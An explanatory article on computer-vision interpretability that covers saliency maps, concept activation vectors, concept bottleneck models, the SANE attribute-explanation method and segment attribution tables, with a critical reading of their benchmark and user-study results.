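# Turning saliency maps into human-readable attributes, and the shortage of attribute labels

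## What does a saliency map show, and what does it leave out?

A saliency map is a heat map that shows how much each pixel or region of an image contributed to a computer vision model's output, such as the label "wolf" for a photograph. Vision models compute their outputs from millions of learned numbers that nobody can read directly, so researchers use saliency maps to check whether the label depends on the wolf or on the snow behind it. The maps are popular, and Grad-CAM, one method for making them, has been cited more than 20,000 times according to Müller (2024) in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*.

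A saliency map shows which part of an image affected a model's output, but not which property of that part mattered. *TextCAM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bird classifier whose map highlights the beak. The classifier may have relied on the beak's shape, colour or texture, and the map doesn't show which. Making the map readable means attaching named attributes to it, such as "golden" or "curved beak". Many methods for doing this learn from images that people have labelled with attributes, but most image datasets have no such labels.

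### Maps from weighted channels

Researchers developed most of these maps for convolutional neural networks, which process an image in layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters over the output of the layer below. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, with high values where its pattern occurs and low values elsewhere. Bau, Zhou and colleagues found in *Network Dissection* (2017) that colour and texture detectors dominate the early layers, while detectors for objects and parts are more common in the late ones.

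The grids are coarse by the last layer. The networks in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) had a final layer of 1,024 channels, each with 13 by 13 or 14 by 14 cells. For an image 224 pixels wide, each cell in a 14 by 14 grid corresponds to a block 16 pixels across.

To get from channels to a class, these networks add up the values in each channel, multiply each total by a weight learned for that class, and sum the results. Write $f_k(x,y)$ for the value of channel $k$ at cell $(x,y)$, and $w_k^c$ for the weight of channel $k$ for class $c$. The class score is then

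$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y).$$

A last step, the softmax, turns the scores of all the classes into probabilities. The class activation map (CAM) comes from doing the same sums in a different order. Instead of first adding up each channel over the whole image, one adds up the weighted channels at each cell:

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y).$$

The map's values add up to the class score, so the map fully accounts for where in the grid the score came from. Stretching the grid to the size of the image gives a heat map. Each class has its own weights, so each has its own map. Zhou and colleagues found that, for a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part.

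The formula also shows why the map doesn't record which features the network responded to. Suppose that, at the cell over a beak, a channel that responds to yellow contributes 6 to the score and a channel that responds to curved outlines contributes another 6. The map's value there is 12. It would also be 12 if the yellow channel had contributed all 12 and the curve channel nothing. The separate contributions exist inside the network, but the map contains only their sum.

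The original CAM works only for networks that pool their channels immediately before the final layer. Grad-CAM removes this restriction by computing the weights from gradients. It takes the rate at which the class score would change with each cell of a channel, averages that rate over the cells, and uses the average as the channel's weight, as described in *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025). Grad-CAM then sets negative values in the finished map to zero. It still adds across channels, so it leaves out the same information as CAM.

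### Maps from masking the input

A second family of methods ignores the inside of the network. These methods hide parts of the image and watch the score. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, do this with random masks. Their procedure starts from a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each of them on or off with equal probability. It enlarges the grid smoothly to a little more than the size of the image, crops it at a random offset, and multiplies the image by it, so that the "off" areas go dark. The model then scores the darkened image. After $N$ masks, the importance of pixel $\lambda$ is

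$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda),$$

where $I$ is the image, $M_i$ the $i$-th mask, $f(I \odot M_i)$ the class score of the masked image, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ the average value of a mask. A pixel gets a high value if the score tended to be high when that pixel was visible.

RISE uses a coarse grid because switching pixels on and off independently would create an enormous number of possible masks, and because small pixel-level changes can make a network's score jump erratically. Even with the coarse grid, Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another. This makes RISE slow, but it works on any model that returns a score.

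Petsiuk and colleagues describe a photograph of sheep in which ResNet50, a standard network, also detected a cow. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and they suggested that the training data contained few black sheep. That is plausible, but the map showed only which animal influenced the result. The researchers inferred that its color was the reason, and the same map would also fit a network that had responded to the animal's outline or pose.

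Saliency maps are usually judged by their faithfulness, meaning how accurately they show what the model used. Petsiuk and colleagues measured this with two tests. The deletion test removes pixels in order of importance and tracks how quickly the class probability falls. The insertion test adds them to a blurred image in the same order and tracks how quickly it rises. Each score is the area under the resulting curve, so a lower score is better for deletion and a higher one for insertion. With ResNet50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion against 0.123 for Grad-CAM, and 0.727 on insertion against 0.677. Petsiuk and colleagues preferred these tests to comparing maps with boxes that people had drawn around objects, because a classifier may recognise a car by the road under it, and a map that shows this should score well.

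Neither deletion nor insertion can separate one attribute from another, though, because blacking out a pixel removes its colour, its texture and its share of the outline all at once. A map can therefore do very well on both tests without showing whether the beak's colour, texture or shape mattered.

### Attributes, parts and concepts

The literature uses the word "attribute" loosely. *Describing Textures in the Wild* (2013) defines a visual attribute as a meaningful property of an object that one can measure visually, such as the shape of a hat or the colour of a ball. *Learning to Predict Visual Attributes in the Wild* (Pham, Kafle and colleagues, 2021) lists colour, texture, shape, size, posture, state and action. Earlier work also counted having a particular part, such as "has legs", and *Visual Genome* (2016) extended the term to emotions, such as "happy".

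In the broad usage, an attribute is any property or part of the pictured thing that people can name. This usage suits saliency maps best, since a map may highlight a region because of a part as easily as because of a colour. A concept is wider and covers any nameable idea that appears in an explanation, including whole objects and scenes. Bau and colleagues assembled a dataset called Broden, in which people had labelled 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures and 32 materials. They added labels for 11 colours by computer.

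Broden also shows why location alone cannot pick out a concept. It gives a black pixel on a cat's leg three correct labels, "cat", "leg" and "black", and a heat map that peaks on that pixel fits all three equally well.

### Two classifiers, one heat map

Zhao and colleagues tested this argument in a small experiment. They used CLEVR, a benchmark of computer-drawn scenes with simple solids, and rendered red and blue cubes and balls, balancing the four combinations so that colour did not predict shape. They froze a single image network, which fixed its channels, and trained two small linear classifiers on top of it, one to tell cubes from balls and the other to tell red from blue. Then they drew Grad-CAM maps for both classifiers on two pictures, a blue cube and a red ball.

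The two maps were nearly identical for each picture. Both covered the object, and neither highlighted a yellow cylinder placed nearby as a distraction. One classifier had learned shape and the other colour, but anyone who saw only the maps would conclude that the classifiers did the same thing.

Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this on two pictures and judged the similarity by eye. The scenes are also about as favourable to the point as possible, because the colour and shape of a lone ball are in the same place. In a natural photograph, the evidence for a colour and for a shape might lie further apart. But one clear counterexample is enough to show that a map does not determine the attribute. The demonstration does not measure how often the ambiguity misleads people in practice.

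Another hint comes from the same paper, where Zhao and colleagues took a shape classifier that had learned to rely on colour and switched off the channels that carried most of the colour information. Its accuracy improved, but its heat maps stayed in the same places. *Why do These Match?* (Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar case outside classification. When a model matches a necklace to a ring because both are golden, a map that highlights the necklace is correct but nearly useless, since the picture contains nothing else.

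### Concept activation vectors

If the separate contributions survive inside the network, one can look for them there. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed a way to do so that much later work builds on. A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in the network's internal features that separates images with a concept from images without it. Testing with CAVs, or TCAV, measures how strongly a class depends on that direction. For the concept "striped" and the class "zebra", the steps are these:

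1. An analyst gathers a set of pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. The analyst runs both sets through the network and records the values of all the channels at one chosen layer. Strung together, these values make each picture a point in a space with many dimensions.
3. A linear classifier finds the flat boundary that best divides the striped points from the random ones. The CAV, $v$, is the direction at right angles to that boundary, towards the striped side.
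4. For each zebra picture $x$, the analyst computes how fast the zebra score would rise if the picture's point moved slightly in that direction. With $f(x)$ for the values at the layer and $h$ for the rest of the network up to the zebra score, this sensitivity is $S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$.
5. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive.

A TCAV score of 0.9 means that a small push towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 90% of the zebra pictures. The score counts only the sign of each sensitivity, not its size, so it doesn't show that stripes account for 90% of the decision.

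Step 3 can mislead because any two sets of pictures, even random ones, yield some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with fresh random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. At one layer, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test.

On two widely used classifiers, the surviving results were mostly sensible. "Red" mattered for fire engines and "striped" for zebras. Using just 30 search-engine pictures per concept, Kim and colleagues found that "arms" was the most important of the tested concepts for dumbbells. They also applied the method to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. That model often graded mild cases (level 1) as moderate, and for level 1 it was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the higher grade. A heat map over the retina might have marked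 the same spots, but the doctor would have had to guess what they represented.

A CAV captures whatever distinguishes the two sets of pictures, which may not be the concept the analyst had in mind. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came out on top, presumably because CEOs are often pictured in pinstriped suits. A TCAV score also describes a whole class and gives no location, so it does not by itself explain any particular heat map. The analyst also has to choose the concept and supply examples of it in advance.

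### What people read off the maps

Kim and colleagues also tested whether people can extract the right concept from saliency maps alone. They built a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed in each picture, and trained four networks on versions with different proportions of wrong captions. A network could learn to rely on the picture, the caption or both. They removed the captions and checked whether accuracy dropped to find out which it used. TCAV scores closely matched the results of this test.

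Then 50 people recruited online looked at saliency maps from two of the four networks. Each person did six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and two types of map. In each task they saw four pictures with their maps, and rated how important the picture and the caption had been to the model. They identified the more important concept 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They felt about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one type of map conveyed the correct answer, the other type did not.

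The experiment is good evidence that people, in this setting, learned almost nothing from these maps about which concept mattered. Fifty people did six tasks each, which gives about 300 judgments. Even if those judgments are treated as independent, the margin of error is roughly six percentage points either way, so 52% is indistinguishable from chance. People often cite the figure for more than it can support. The participants never saw TCAV scores, so nobody measured whether they would have done better with them. Both types of map tested compute importance pixel by pixel from gradients, and the study did not test CAM or RISE. The caption and the object also occupy different parts of the picture, so a participant could in principle have answered from location alone. The study therefore shows these maps failing to convey location, which is supposed to be their strength, and provides little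 evidence about cases where the location is clear but the concept is not.

A larger study gives more direct evidence on those cases. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) had 1,150 people study a classifier's outputs, with or without saliency maps, and then predict its output on new pictures without maps. One task used a husky-or-wolf classifier that relied on the background. By the last session, people trained with Grad-CAM predicted its output correctly 84% of the time, against 63% for those who had seen no maps. People trained with the two types of map from the experiment by Kim and colleagues reached 73% and 78%. The gains were smaller on a leaf-identification task. On a set of ImageNet pictures, half of which the classifier had got wrong, no type of map gave an overall benefit, and people trained with Grad-CAM ended at 54%, against 59% for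 those trained without maps.

This pattern fits the distinction between "where" and "what" fairly well. A heat map can show that a model uses the snow, because that is a fact about location. Colin and colleagues also found that standard faithfulness scores did not predict when maps would help. A map's complexity and the difficulty people had in telling "what" feature it pointed to seemed to predict this better. The evidence is suggestive, not conclusive, because there were only three tasks and the ImageNet task may have been harder in other ways.

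In a review of 68 user studies, Müller found that saliency maps sometimes improve human performance but often have no effect or make it worse. The task made a large difference to the results, while the choice of map made surprisingly little. The 52% result is therefore not an outlier, though it is among the more discouraging findings.

### From map to attribute

Another way to avoid the problem is to build the attributes into the model. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first scores a list of named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write this as $f(g(x))$, where $g$ turns the image $x$ into concept scores and $f$ turns the scores into a prediction. They built one CBM that grades arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and another that identifies 200 bird species from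 112 attributes, such as wing colour. A user can change "bone spur" from yes to no and see whether the grade changes, which no heat map allows. The best bird model was modestly less accurate than an ordinary network, with errors on 19.9% of pictures against 17.5%. However, training a CBM requires concept labels. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also repeats a known caveat, that scores trained together with the final prediction can carry information about the class beyond the presence or absence of each concept. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a CBM has the opposite limitation to a saliency map, since it names the concept without showing where in the picture it is.

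Translating an existing model's saliency map into words first requires a vocabulary, meaning a list of attributes. If "curved beak" is not on the list, no method that chooses from the list can return it. Bau and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own dataset, Broden, where even a meaningful channel scores badly if it matches a concept the dataset lacks.

The next requirement is a way to detect each attribute in an image, preferably at a particular place. This requires labels. Thirty pictures may be enough for a single concept, but labeling all 11,788 photographs in the bird dataset of Koh and colleagues for all 112 attributes would require people to make about 1.3 million yes-or-no judgments.

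Even a perfect attribute detector would not show which attributes the model used. In the CLEVR experiment, a detector would correctly report "red" inside the highlighted region for both classifiers, but the ball's color does not explain the shape classifier's output. Translating a saliency map into attributes therefore also requires a test of whether the model used the attribute. The test has to vary the attribute while leaving the rest of the picture unchanged, either in the image itself or, as TCAV does, along a direction inside the network.

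## How can labelled attributes be matched to a saliency map?

When a dataset has attribute labels, they can supply a word for the region that a saliency map highlights. Plummer and colleagues built a method for this called Salient Attributes for Network Explanation (SANE). It explains why a model scores two images as similar by returning a heat map over one of them and a single attribute, such as "golden". Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* that few others have tried to explain similarity through concepts.

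### A heat map for a pair of images

An image similarity model turns each image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and compares the two lists. The models in this study use cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The heat map explains this similarity score, which depends on both images, because the model does not predict a class. SANE explains one image at a time, the "query", and leaves the other, the "reference", unchanged.

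SANE produces the heat map with RISE, the random-masking method. It applies 2,000 masks to the query and, for each one, records the masked query's similarity to the unmasked reference instead of the class score that RISE normally records.

Plummer and colleagues also tried masking both images, which was slower (5.8 seconds per map instead of 0.3) and can give contradictory results. In their example, two garments match if both have a special button or both lack it. Covering the button on one garment lowers the score, but covering it on both brings the score back up.

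RISE's saliency maps scored 61.2 on the insertion test and 46.8 on the deletion test for fashion pictures, and 77.8 and 74.9 for animal pictures. If the tests added and removed pixels in random order, a random set would be visible at every step of either test, so the two scores would be equal. The gap between them is 14.4 points for fashion but only 2.9 for animals, which suggests that the animal maps are not much better than a random ordering of the pixels.

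Roberts and colleagues argue more generally that masking may make a model's response unreliable, because a partly hidden image is unlike anything in the training data. They tested six vision networks on collages of small pictures. Hiding one picture in a collage moved the embedding further from those of normal images than removing the same concept directly from the embedding did.

### One map per attribute

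SANE's attribute predictor is a separate network, similar to those used to produce class activation maps. Its last layer has one channel per attribute. Each channel is an attribute activation map, a coarse grid with high values where the predictor finds evidence for that attribute. The predictor averages the values in each grid, and a softmax turns these averages into confidences that add up to 1.

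The confidences sum to 1, so for an image with four true attributes, the training target is 0.25 for each of the four and 0 for all the others. Plummer and colleagues penalise the difference between target $a_i$ and confidence $\hat a_i$ with a Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. They set the threshold between the two at a difference of 1. Since both numbers lie between 0 and 1, their difference never exceeds the threshold, and the loss is always half the squared error.

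A predictor trained this way reports what is in the picture, which need not be what the similarity model used. A second loss connects the two. For each training image, SANE picks up to five similar reference images and makes a saliency map for each. Write $\mathcal{M}$ for these $K$ saliency maps and $\mathcal{N}$ for the activation maps of the attributes that the image's labels list as present. The map-matching loss is

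$$L_{hm} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\mathbf{m}\in\mathcal{M}}\ \min_{\mathbf{n}\in\mathcal{N}}\ \|\mathbf{m}-\mathbf{n}\|_2 .$$

For each saliency map, the formula gives the distance to the closest activation map among the true attributes, and training reduces that distance. Only the closest map counts because some true attributes may be irrelevant to a particular match. Suppose a shirt has the labels "white", "cotton" and "formal", and a comparison with a jacket highlights the collar. If the map for "formal" is the closest to the collar, training pulls it closer and leaves the other two alone. The total loss is the Huber loss plus 0.005 times $L_{hm}$.

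The map-matching loss also made the predictor slightly better at predicting attributes. Plummer and colleagues measured this with mean average precision, a standard score for how well a classifier ranks true labels above false ones. Adding the loss to a plain attribute classifier raised the score from 53.2 to 56.0 on fashion pictures and from 65.1 to 67.2 on animal pictures.

The method assumes that at least one labelled attribute explains each match. When none does, the minimum still selects one, and training pulls that unrelated attribute's map towards the highlighted region. The loss also compares only locations. On a white lace dress, the maps for "white" and "lace" should both cover the whole dress, so comparing them with the saliency map can't show which attribute mattered. As with the red and blue cubes and balls, something other than the map has to resolve the ambiguity.

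### Ranking the attributes

To explain a new pair, SANE makes a saliency map $\mathbf{m}$ for the query and gives every attribute $i$ a score:

$$e_i = \phi_1\,\hat a_i + \phi_2\cos(\mathbf{m},\mathbf{n}_i) + \phi_3\,T_i .$$

The first term is the predictor's confidence that the attribute is present, and the second is the cosine similarity between the saliency map and the attribute's own map. $T_i$ is the attribute's TCAV score, computed from a concept activation vector in the similarity model's embedding. Plummer and colleagues replaced the class score that TCAV normally needs with a triplet loss, which takes three images and is low when the first is closer to the second than to the third. They chose the three weights $\phi$ by searching on held-out data.

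Here is an example with invented numbers. The query is a white lace dress with a small floral print, and the saliency map highlights its lace sleeves. The weights are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.05, which Plummer and colleagues used for fashion pictures in an early version of the paper. In that version, the third term was the share of held-out pairs that the attribute explained best, which was later replaced by a TCAV score.

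| Attribute | Confidence | Map similarity | TCAV score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| floral | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.545 |
| white | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.610 |
| lace | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.755 |

For "lace" the sum is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.755. It wins because its map fits best, although the predictor was more confident of the other two. If the saliency map had covered the whole dress, so that "white" matched it as well as "lace" did, at 0.80, the total for "white" would be 0.790 and it would win on confidence and TCAV. But each attribute's TCAV score is calculated for the whole similarity model and is the same for every pair of images. When two attributes occupy the same place, SANE therefore chooses between them by how recognisable each one is and how much it matters on average, neither of which is evidence about this particular match.

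Reporting only one attribute is a further simplification. In an example from Roberts and colleagues, a striped shirt is matched with a striped blouse. A heat map labelled "striped" may capture the main reason for the match, but it leaves out other contributing features, such as the neckline. SANE could also list its second- and third-ranked attributes, but Plummer and colleagues evaluated only the top one.

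### Two datasets with different kinds of labels

The fashion pictures come from Polyvore Outfits, a collection of 365,054 product images grouped into outfits and labelled with 205 attributes. The similarity model for this dataset scores compatibility, meaning how well two items go together, so a white dress can match black leggings. *Effectively Leveraging Attributes for Visual Similarity* (Mishra, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the dataset's makers picked visual concepts by hand from common words in the items' titles and descriptions, then labelled the images automatically. A description rarely lists every property of a garment, so a missing label does not mean the attribute is absent.

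The labels are also sparse. In the early version of the SANE paper, a randomly chosen attribute was among an image's labels only 1.3% of the time. With 205 attributes, that is fewer than three labels per image on average.

Mishra and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether the 205 words cover what makes clothes go together. They trained a model to judge outfits from predicted attributes alone. It chose the correct item out of four to complete an outfit 69.5% of the time, compared with 74.1% for an earlier model that used image features directly. Errors in the predicted attributes may account for part of the gap, but the result suggests that the vocabulary misses something. They add that combinations matter in fashion. For example, black and orange items often go together but may not if red is also present, and a single attribute per image cannot express that.

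The animal pictures come from Animals with Attributes 2, which has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal and a list of 85 attributes. Plummer and colleagues used 40 kinds for training and 10 for testing. They trained the similarity model themselves, with a loss that places pictures of the same kind of animal near each other.

The animal labels are assigned per class, so every hippopotamus has the same labels, including one that is mostly under water. ISTA (2017), the research institute that hosts the dataset, describes 85 numeric values for each class, taken from a table that goes back to a 1991 psychology paper. *Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian, Lampert and colleagues, 2017) introduced the dataset, with photographs from 2016 and attributes reused from the dataset's predecessor. Some attributes, such as "smart" and "fast", do not correspond to any region of a photograph. SANE can still choose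 them, and Plummer and colleagues show an example in which one animal matches another "because B is smart".

### Removing an attribute by swapping the picture

Ideally, one would check whether an attribute mattered by changing only that attribute in the image. Plummer and colleagues do this once, by recolouring a white dress. Their similarity model gave the dress and black leggings a score of 0.16, and SANE explained the dress's side of the match with "white". Changing the dress to three other colours lowered the score to −0.08, −0.34 and −0.15, while changing it to black raised the score to 0.67. This is good evidence that colour affected the score, and it also shows that the effect of removing "white" depends on the colour that replaces it.

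Nobody can edit most attributes so cleanly. A lace dress without the lace is a different dress, so Plummer and colleagues look for one:

1. SANE takes the attributes that the labels list as present in the query and uses its ranking formula to pick the one that best explains the score.
2. A search through the test images finds pictures without that label whose other attributes are as close as possible to the query's. For clothes, the replacement must be the same type of item, so only a shoe can replace a shoe.
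3. The similarity model compares the five closest replacements with the reference, and the result is the average relative change in the score.

In this deletion test for attributes, the score should fall if the attribute was important. For the insertion test, SANE picks an absent attribute that ought to matter, the search finds similar pictures that have it, and the score should rise.

For clothes, the procedure is noisy but reasonable. Plummer and colleagues acknowledge that several attributes may change at once, so they average over five replacements. A replacement for a striped top may also be striped if its description doesn't mention stripes. And with fewer than three labels per image, even a random choice will often pick the best one.

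The procedure cannot work as intended for animals. All pictures of a species have the same labels, so every picture of a hippopotamus is labelled "bulbous". To find a picture without that label, the search has to return another species, and the test set contains only nine others. Shape, colour, size and background then change along with the attribute.

This affects the score because the similarity model learned to separate species. If the query and the reference show the same species, replacing the query will tend to lower their similarity regardless of the attribute in the explanation. Half of the test pairs were labelled as similar, which for this model presumably means the same species. Choosing an attribute at random causes the same kind of swap, so comparing SANE with random choice corrects for some of this effect.

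The comparison doesn't correct for the choice of replacement species. Suppose nearly all the land animals in the test set share an attribute with the pig. Removing that attribute may leave only a whale as a replacement, and the score will fall sharply. If the removed attribute is rarer, the replacement might be another stocky land animal, and the score will hardly move. In both cases the size of the fall depends on how different the replacement animal is, and the similarity model may not have used either attribute. A method that favours attributes dividing the animals into very different groups can therefore do well on this test without explaining individual matches.

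### How much the saliency map adds

The results for the most informative variants are below. Higher is better for insertion, and lower (more negative) is better for deletion.

| Method | Fashion, insertion | Fashion, deletion | Animals, insertion | Animals, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random attribute | 25.3 | −6.3 | 2.1 | −8.5 |
| TCAV alone | 28.0 | −8.5 | 3.4 | −22.0 |
| Confidence alone | 26.3 | −9.8 | 0.1 | −3.0 |
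| Confidence and map matching | 27.1 | −10.9 | 6.0 | −10.7 |
| Full SANE | 31.5 | −11.8 | 6.2 | −24.1 |

Full SANE has the best score in every column, but the saliency map contributes little to its most impressive one, −24.1 for deletion on animals. TCAV alone reaches −22.0 without using the saliency map or the reference image. It ranks the attributes once for the whole model, and every picture of a species has the same labels, so it must name the same attribute for every hippopotamus, whatever animal is in the reference image. With ten test species, it can give at most ten different answers.

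Even those 2.1 points may not be due to the map, because full SANE also adds the predictor's confidence, and Plummer and colleagues did not test TCAV with confidence alone. They also give no margins of error for these scores. Without TCAV, map matching improves the animal deletion score from −3.0, with confidence alone, to −10.7. A random choice scores −8.5, so most of that gain only makes up for confidence doing worse than random.

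The saliency map looks more useful in the other columns. On animal insertion, confidence and map matching together reach 6.0, and TCAV adds only 0.2. On fashion deletion, a predictor trained without saliency maps scores −8.1. Training it with them gives −9.8, and also matching the maps at test time gives −10.9. The saliency maps therefore contribute 2.8 points, compared with 0.9 from TCAV. These gains are modest, but they come from the dataset where the maps scored better and where a replacement is at least the same type of item. On fashion insertion, the two components seem to complement each other, since the full method gains 3.5 points over TCAV alone and 4.4 over the version without TCAV.

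A better attribute classifier does not necessarily give better explanations. Plummer and colleagues also trained classifiers with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and this version had the best recognition scores of all when the map-matching loss was added. As an explanation method on fashion pictures, however, it scored 25.8 for insertion and −5.9 for deletion, about the same as choosing at random. Recognising what is in a picture evidently gives little information about what the similarity model responded to.

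The public code from Plummer and colleagues includes commands for comparing saliency maps and training the attribute predictor, but none for the attribute insertion and deletion tests. Anyone checking these numbers would have to rebuild the tests from the written description.

### Do the attributes help people?

In the early version of the paper, 20 people judged whether SANE's attribute or a random one better explained a match. They preferred SANE's about 69% of the time for fashion and 80% for animals. This is a weak test, since a random attribute is often untrue of the picture. People could prefer SANE's attribute because it described the item, whether or not the model had used it.

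The published version has a harder task. Plummer and colleagues showed people an image A and two candidates, B and C, and asked which candidate the model had scored as the better match for A, so guessing would be right half the time. They divided 59 participants among seven conditions with different explanations and gave each person ten questions. Afterwards, the participants reported whether the explanations had helped.

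| Explanation shown | Fashion, correct | Animals, correct | Fashion, found it helpful | Animals, found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 42.0% | – | – |
| Random maps | 66.0% | 50.0% | 20.0% | 18.2% |
| Saliency maps | 56.7% | 53.8% | 100.0% | 87.5% |
| Most confident attribute | 62.5% | 53.1% | 66.7% | 69.2% |
| SANE attribute | 68.9% | 61.3% | 66.7% | 87.5% |
| Random maps and SANE attribute | 65.8% | 59.2% | 75.0% | 66.7% |
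| Saliency maps and SANE attribute | 70.0% | 52.5% | 55.6% | 62.5% |

The fashion results fit the idea that a saliency map can mislead people when it is shown without an attribute. People who saw only saliency maps were right 56.7% of the time, compared with 66.0% for people who saw no explanation, yet everyone who saw only the maps called them helpful. Plummer and colleagues suspect that these people misread why a region was highlighted. People who saw only SANE's attribute were right 68.9% of the time, and those who saw both the attribute and the map were right 70.0% of the time.

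The study is too small to establish these differences. Its 59 participants were split into seven groups of eight or nine, and with ten questions each, a group gave at most about 84 answers per dataset. The margin of error for the difference between two such groups is around 14 percentage points. Both the fall from 66.0% to 56.7% and the rise to 68.9% are within that margin. The extra 1.1 points for showing the map with the attribute are not evidence on their own that the map helped. "Every one of them" also refers to only a handful of people.

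On animals, SANE's attribute raised accuracy from 42.0% to 61.3%. That difference is larger than the margin, but it is partly due to people without explanations doing worse than if they had guessed at random. The gain over the group that saw random maps is only 11.3 points. Adding real saliency maps to the attributes lowered accuracy to 52.5%, while adding random maps lowered it only to 59.2%. Chance could explain this too, although it is roughly what one would expect if the animal maps contain little information and people rely on them anyway.

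The most relevant comparison for SANE is with the attribute the predictor was most confident of, because both groups read a sentence of the same form and only the choice of word differed. SANE's word did better by 6.4 points on fashion and 8.2 on animals. Neither difference is convincing alone, but both favour SANE on two quite different datasets, and choosing by confidence alone also did worse than full SANE in the automatic tests. It is still unclear how much of the advantage comes from the saliency map, since none of the seven groups saw attributes chosen by TCAV alone.

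## How else can labels tie attributes to a prediction?

SANE relies on a separate network to predict attributes, but labels can also tie attributes to a prediction without one. With region masks, one can average the saliency inside each named region. With image-level labels, which list attributes without locating them, one can find which attributes each channel responds to. One can also use image-level labels to turn an attribute into a direction inside a network, then map the pixels that affect it.

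### Averaging saliency over named regions

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, propose Segment Attribution Tables (SATs). A SAT lists the named regions of a picture together with the average saliency in each. Write $A(x,y)$ for the saliency at a pixel and $M_i(x,y)$ for the mask of region $i$, which is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. The mean saliency of the region is

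$$\bar a_i = \frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{x,y} M_i(x,y)\,A(x,y), \qquad Z_i = \sum_{x,y} M_i(x,y),$$

where $Z_i$ is the number of pixels in the region. Some saliency methods also produce negative values. For these, Hinns and Martens average first and take the absolute value afterwards, so a region whose pixels pull in opposite directions ends up near zero. They then rank the regions, because ranks are easier to compare across pictures than raw saliency values.

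Here is an example with invented numbers for a photograph of a zebra.

| Region | Pixels | Total saliency | Mean saliency | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| watermark | 400 | 3.4 | 0.0085 | 1 |
| eyes | 200 | 1.2 | 0.0060 | 2 |
| stripes | 6,000 | 12.0 | 0.0020 | 3 |

The stripes have the most total saliency but rank last because the formula divides by area. Something similar may have happened when Hinns and Martens applied the method to 100 real zebra photographs and a standard ImageNet classifier. "Stripes" came eighth out of twelve regions, behind the ears, legs and tail. Kim and colleagues had found with TCAV that "striped" matters for zebras, though in other networks. Even without that difference, the results need not conflict, because a pattern that covers the whole animal can contribute a lot in total but little per pixel. SATs also store the total, so a user can check both.

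Combining the tables of many pictures requires a rule for missing regions. Relative aggregation averages a region's rank over only the pictures that contain it. Absolute aggregation includes every picture and ranks a missing region one place below the regions that are present. Suppose the watermark ranks first in one zebra picture and is missing from a second, which has only eyes and stripes. The absolute rule ranks it third in the second picture, so its average rank is 2, while the relative rule counts only the first picture and gives it an average of 1. In the real zebra photographs, "hooves" had the best relative rank of all twelve regions, 2.56, but the segmenter found hooves in only 32 pictures, and their absolute rank was 7.02.

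The formula for mean saliency comes from *Global Saliency* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2019), which studied a classifier of skin lesions. Doctors often mark the site of a biopsy in ink, and the ink appeared in 48% to 76% of the pictures, depending on the diagnosis. Pfau and colleagues trained a segmenter to outline the ink, then averaged the saliency on the ink across the dataset. Melanoma pictures had more saliency on ink than pictures of most other diagnoses. Except in melanoma and one benign type of growth, accuracy fell as saliency on ink rose. This is consistent with the model treating ink as evidence for those two diagnoses. When they retrained the model on data in which ink was equally common in every class, the differences between classes shrank, but not by enough to rule out chance.

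Hinns and Martens point out that an average for a single region is hard to interpret. A value of 15 for ink means little without the value for the lesion. Ranking many regions provides that comparison. *From Hope to Safety* (2023) instead divides the absolute saliency inside a mask by the total for the whole picture. This gives a share between 0 and 1, but large regions tend to get large shares just because of their size.

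### A planted watermark and a biased dataset

Hinns and Martens tested whether SATs can expose a shortcut by adding a text watermark to a random corner of some of the zebra pictures in a set of ImageNet photographs of horses and zebras. They trained networks on versions of the data with different proportions of watermarked images, then tested each network on a clean test set and a watermarked one. The table gives the watermark's average rank among twelve regions on the watermarked set.

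| Zebra training pictures with a watermark | Average rank of the watermark |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.50 |
| 10% | 9.74 |
| 15% | 4.98 |
| 20% | 3.88 |
| 25% | 2.27 |
| 50% | 1.92 |

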